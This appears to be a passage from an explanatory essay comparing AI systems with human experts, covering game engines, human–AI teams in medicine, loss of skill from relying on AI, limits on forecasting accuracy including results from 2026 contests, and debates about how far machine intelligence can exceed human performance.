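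Tension in professional Go games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. Engines now score only slightly higher on this measure than professionals. AlphaGo cannot have started the rise, because Go programs were still much weaker than professionals when it began. Tension is also a poor measure of strength, since beginners' games have more of it than experts' games. Cerioli and colleagues find that people's error rates climb as the fighting becomes more complicated, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter the kind of position that engines tend to play into, but they still handle it less accurately than engines do.

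### Lessons from AlphaZero for four grandmasters

Go players mostly worked out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters. They searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that went with a particular kind of plan. They kept only patterns that contained something absent from human games and helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves. They then selected chess positions to illustrate each idea.

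Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700, first chose moves in some of these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's lines for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The numbers of positions below are calculated from the percentages and totals in the paper.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
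|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 46 percent. That is encouraging after so little teaching. But each player solved only one to five more positions, and the second set may have been easier. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines would have helped show whether the lines caused the improvement.

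One idea was to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it, because the moved pawn would make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this idea found AlphaZero's plan in none of four positions beforehand and in two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster did not seem to learn an idea about giving up a pawn to gain space. In their comments, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies.

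Even after the lessons, the grandmasters missed more than half of the moves. People can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but there is no evidence yet of how much.

### Do people with AI beat AI alone?

A person working with an AI has to know when to overrule it. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 percent of questions. If she always accepted the AI's answer, she would be as accurate as the AI. To do better, she has to choose the correct answer in more than 69 percent of their disagreements. The table shows how this threshold rises as the AI improves.

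| AI's accuracy | Share of disagreements she must judge correctly to beat the AI | Accuracy if she judges all of them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 69% | 98% |
| 95% | 83% | 99% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.8% |

A pair can therefore do much better than either member in theory, and still do worse than the AI in practice.

Chess has gone through these stages. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match where each could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They ran several programs and were good at deciding which to trust in each position. Chess engines have since become so strong that people rarely improve on them. In correspondence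 chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, the great majority of top-level games now end in draws.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had tested people, an AI system and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding the AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, while adding a person worsened them by 0.54 where the AI was better.

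In one of these experiments, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the pair 69 percent. In another, which involved identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. Pairs did better at creative tasks than at decisions, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks. Most of the systems were also much weaker than today's models.

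Later studies of medicine mostly fit the same pattern. In a randomised trial published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only the usual reference works, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of answers to health questions, suggests that the human contribution can shrink quickly. Doctors shown answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models could improve on them, but a separate group shown answers from its April 2025 models could not. The test may favour machines, because OpenAI used a model to grade the answers and doctors don't normally write long replies to strangers.

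People without training can do far worse with a model than the model does alone. In a British study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, about 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and decided what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35 percent, no better than those who used search engines or any other method they chose. The people using models often left out important symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, somebody has to describe a real patient's symptoms, so a score for the model alone partly reflects the neat description that researchers gave it.

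A better division of the work can help. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read the riskiest. In the final results, published in 2026, screening found 80.5 percent of cancers this way, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read every mammogram, with no increase in false alarms. The trial had no group in which the program decided alone, so it does not show whether adding radiologists improved on the program's own results.

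### Does relying on AI weaken skill?

Go professionals study with a program and then play without it. Many other people use AI while they do their work, which may give them less practice.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported possible signs of this among doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the unaided examinations afterwards, the figure fell to 22.4 percent of 648 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

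A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, but its cause is uncertain. The study was observational, so the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The computer scientist Venet Osmani noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, nearly doubled in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The later examinations with AI also found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without AI in the earlier period. Since such systems usually raise detection, something besides lost skill had probably changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

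Experiments give clearer evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. These students did even better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as those who had never had AI.

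Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found a similar effect among programmers in 2026. They asked 52 people, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not reliably faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. People who let the assistant write most of the code tended to score lowest, and those who asked it to explain things did much better. These groups were small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the most motivated may simply have asked more questions.

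The harm from lost skill depends on what people still have to do. A driver who can no longer read a paper map loses little while her navigation system works. A programmer who has to catch an AI's mistakes needs much of the knowledge that the participants who used the assistant failed to acquire. With less knowledge, she will judge fewer disagreements correctly, even though she needs to judge more of them correctly as models improve.

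## How much room is there above human performance?

Every task has a ceiling, the best possible performance at it. A sensible ten-year-old can reach the ceiling in tic-tac-toe, and the best human players came close to it in draughts. Marion Tinsley, the leading draughts player of the twentieth century, lost only a handful of games in about forty years, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chess had much more room for improvement, and the best engines are now rated about 700 Elo points above the human record.

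Mathematics has no known ceiling. In the October test by First Proof (2026), one AI system solved nine of ten research problems, and at least one system solved each problem. But mathematicians already had solutions of at most 12 pages to all ten, so even a perfect score would only have matched what people had done, and many problems in mathematics would have remained unsolved.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly asks in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) why the limit of intelligence could not be at or just above the human level. People turned out to be well below the limit in chess and Go. Kelly also denies that intelligence is a single quantity. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. If he is right, we can infer little about the room above human performance in one field from the room in another.

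### Irreducible error

Forecasting accuracy has a limit because events depend partly on chance and on facts nobody can observe. The error that would remain even for the best possible forecaster is called irreducible error.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning an election scores (1 − 0.7)<sup>2</sup> = 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 if she loses.

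Suppose that candidates in a certain position win a share *q* of the time, and that a forecaster always gives them a probability *p*. Her average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, and (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> is the part a forecaster could avoid. If *q* is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21. Someone who always says 60 percent averages 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent averages 0.25. Such small differences are hard to detect. Over fifty elections of this kind, the forecaster who says 60 percent would beat the perfect one about 22 percent of the time.

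The amount of irreducible error also depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose a local poll would show that half of these candidates have a 95 percent chance and the other half 45 percent. A forecaster who reads the poll can average 0.15, compared with a best possible score of 0.21 without it. AI systems can do a great deal of this reading. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville describes an agent from Preseen, a company he works with, that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

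Nobody can observe *q* for an election held only once, so the irreducible error is hard to measure. One clue is whether some people forecast much better than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on superforecasters, the most accurate people in the field. Forecasting 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the ceiling, but the study does not show how close superforecasters are to it.

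### Two predictions from 2025

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error in many important fields. They make two definite predictions:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools.
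- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The predictions concern trained people, so beating the general public would not refute them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses. One such weakness is poor calibration, where events that someone calls 90 percent likely happen, say, only 75 percent of the time. A generous allowance would make the first prediction much harder to refute, because good calibration is a large part of forecasting well.

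### Forecasting contests in 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting contest had hundreds of entrants, and Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

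The Cup is a poor test of the prediction, because its human entrants compete as individuals, are not necessarily the best forecasters, and in many cases answer few questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Luck also has a large effect, because a season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville, in Telling the Future, compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

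ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. The other questions come from data series such as share prices, where a program has the advantage of being able to look up many figures.

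The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, though, and the AI systems answer newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this statistically, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July results, objects that the benchmark leaves out teamwork and forecast updates. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells forecasts made by people, but its point about teamwork is still important because the prediction is particularly about teams.

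Metaculus's FutureEval matches the prediction most closely. In its spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, and professional forecasters answered some of the same ones. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals finished just ahead of a team of the ten best bots in the summer round. The bots' score relative to the professionals rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

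On a yes-or-no question, this score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was typically about 18 percent lower, and −0.26 means about 0.3 percent lower.

The summer difference is much too small to count as a human victory. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 94 percent of the time. But the result implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could actually be as much as 6 points better. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Combining more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

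| Test in 2026 | Human side | Result | Fit with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, summer | Individuals who chose to enter | AI first, second and fifth | Poor: no trained team |
| ForecastBench, July | Superforecasters, from 2024 | No significant difference | Partial: trained people, but old forecasts and no teamwork |
| FutureEval, summer | Ten professionals as a team | No significant difference | Good: a trained team, though not only on geopolitics |

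The first prediction has held so far, since none of these tests shows AI meaningfully ahead of a trained team. If the near-tie is due to a limit set by irreducible error, the bots should level off at about the professionals' score; otherwise, they will soon be ahead. The small change between spring and summer fits such a limit, but two rounds are too few to tell. Forecasts several years ahead are even harder to judge, because competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough.

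Even if humans and machines have both reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, machines are far cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times says that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Persuasion and self-interest

In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

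These opponents were trained people, as the second prediction requires, but the results do not clearly meet its other condition, that people act against their own self-interest. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after a debate usually loses nothing. A donation costs money, but many donors think the money is well spent. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about an earlier study, in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity.

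The prediction therefore stands as they worded it. But they had also given persuasion as an example of a field where people are close to the limit, and the new results count against that. If an AI can raise nearly three times as much as professionals, the professionals were far from the limit in fundraising.

A direct test would require persuading people to do something that clearly harms them, such as handing their savings to a swindler, and no ethics committee would allow it. Researchers could use small losses instead, but the results might not hold for large ones, because people are probably harder to persuade when they have more to lose.

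### When thinking is only part of the work

Faster thinking barely helps once other work takes up nearly all of a project's time. Amdahl's law limits this gain, as it does the gain from extra workers. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time and a machine does it *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its old time. The speed-up is 1 divided by that fraction.

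Suppose a five-year laboratory project consists of four years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow. If the thinking ran 1,000 times as fast, the project would still take a year and about a day and a half. Thinking took up 80 percent of the original time, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.0008), or about 5.

The table gives the speed-up for other projects. A model that writes 100 tokens a second thinks roughly 30 times as fast as a human, and the first column of results uses that factor.

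| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 30 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 23 | 91 | 100 |

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and reasoning about the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet and living things take time to grow. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that simulations can speed up science, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and scientists need experiments to check whether the omission matters.

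In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the need for experiments and equipment will slow progress, but they expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few physical experiments. In others, AI systems could reuse old data, run better simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing the most useful experiments. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and run more experiments at once.

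Most of these measures shrink the part of the project assumed to be fixed in Amdahl's law. If better planning cut the year of waiting to three months, the five-year project would run about 20 times as fast. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over decades, so it also supports Kelly's point that the data have to come from somewhere.

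The two sides disagree about whether thinking can replace experiments indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat research effort as proportional to *C*<sup>0.7</sup> × *P*<sup>0.3</sup>, where *C* is the amount of thinking and *P* is the amount of physical labour and equipment. They then raise this to the power 0.75, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. With *P* fixed, 1,000 times as much thinking makes technology advance about 38 times as fast at first. In their formula, enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment, so the speedup has no upper limit. Under Amdahl's law, a project that is 30 percent physical could never run more than 3.3 times as fast, however much thinking was added.

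Real research is somewhere in between. A better-designed trial may need fewer patients, but no design can show within a month whether a drug is safe to take for ten years. In a footnote, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a less favourable model, in which researchers gradually run out of useful tasks to do in parallel. In that model, ten million times as much research effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear on those assumptions.

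### Chaos and other limits

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow roughly exponentially. Suppose an error that starts at size *e* doubles every *D* days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches *E*. After *t* days the error is *e* × 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup>, so the forecast is useful for

*t* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*)

days. Each halving of the initial error therefore adds the same fixed time, *D*. If errors double every two days and *E* is 32 times *e*, the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments twice as accurate would extend it to twelve days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend it only to about thirty.

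In the real atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm, so beyond some point each halving of the measurement error adds less forecast time than the one before. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, however good the measurements. Hindustan Times puts the limit at about 15 days. Nobody has found an equivalent figure for politics, but an election can depend on something as hard to foresee as a candidate's sudden illness.

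Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence. The table summarises them.

| Kind of limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot outrun light, erasing information uses energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough take as long as the process they study |
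| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what anyone can predict or control |
| Computational complexity | Some problems take too many steps for any practical computer |
| Logic | Some questions have no answer that a proof or a computation can reach |

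Complexity limits machines in a similar way to chaos. If each item added to a problem doubles the number of steps, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. But such calculations often describe the worst case, and real problems can be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a famously hard problem, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Genewein and colleagues add that approximate solutions are often good enough and take far less computation.

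People are subject to the same limits, but the table does not show how close human performance is to them. It also does not show whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing.

The theory of ideal learning also leaves open how far people are below the best possible performance. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent, considers every computable explanation of what it observes and gives simpler ones more weight. No other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds, weighted in the same way. But AIXI is impossible to compute, so it proves only that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from given data.

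### Could a machine understand things that people cannot?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks machines cannot have a better kind of mind than people have. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. This resembles Turing's result that one digital computer can imitate any other. In Deutsch's view, a machine can differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can use technology to increase their own. He thinks believing some explanations are forever beyond human understanding is much like believing in the supernatural.

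However, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. A person with a pencil and enough paper could do all of a language model's arithmetic, but if the model needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token and she does one a second, the first token will take her about 6,300 years. She may also understand nothing of what she has written. Deutsch's claim is about understanding, which is more than following a program, so it does not follow from the universality of computers and needs separate support.

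Bostrom argues that minds can differ in quality. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, he observes that small differences in brain size and wiring between humans and other apes led to large differences in what they achieved. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and engineers could change a machine's size and design by far more than that.

He also emphasises specialised circuits. Recognising a chair takes a huge amount of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain has dedicated circuits for vision. Textbook geometry feels hard because people have to use general reasoning. A machine with equally good circuits for engineering or business strategy might recognise at once what people work out slowly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds the example of people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are otherwise intelligent.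 Similarly, there may be abilities that no human has ever had.

Deutsch can reply that our ancestors crossed a threshold that other apes did not, and that once a mind can understand any explanation, there is no further threshold to cross. This is a good reply to the comparison with apes, but it leaves open how well people use that ability, since such a mind could still be slow, forgetful and often wrong. Bostrom suspects that we are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because our ancestors started one as soon as they were able to.

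Some of the dispute is about words. Suppose a proof has a million interdependent steps. A mathematician could check every step and still never grasp the whole argument. Deutsch could call this limit a shortage of memory and Bostrom could call it a difference in quality, but both would expect a machine that could hold the whole proof at once to do better.

People might also have an advantage in the quality of their thinking. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines exchange information much faster, so they may have less need for such models and never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give language models many human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues do not know whether that is enough.

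Teaching experiments could provide better evidence. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play learned some of its ideas quickly, which fits Deutsch's view. They still missed more than half of its moves, but they had received very little teaching. If people still missed such moves after years of good teaching, that would support Bostrom. If they eventually learned to find them all, Deutsch would have a stronger case, though the machine would have been the better player throughout those years.
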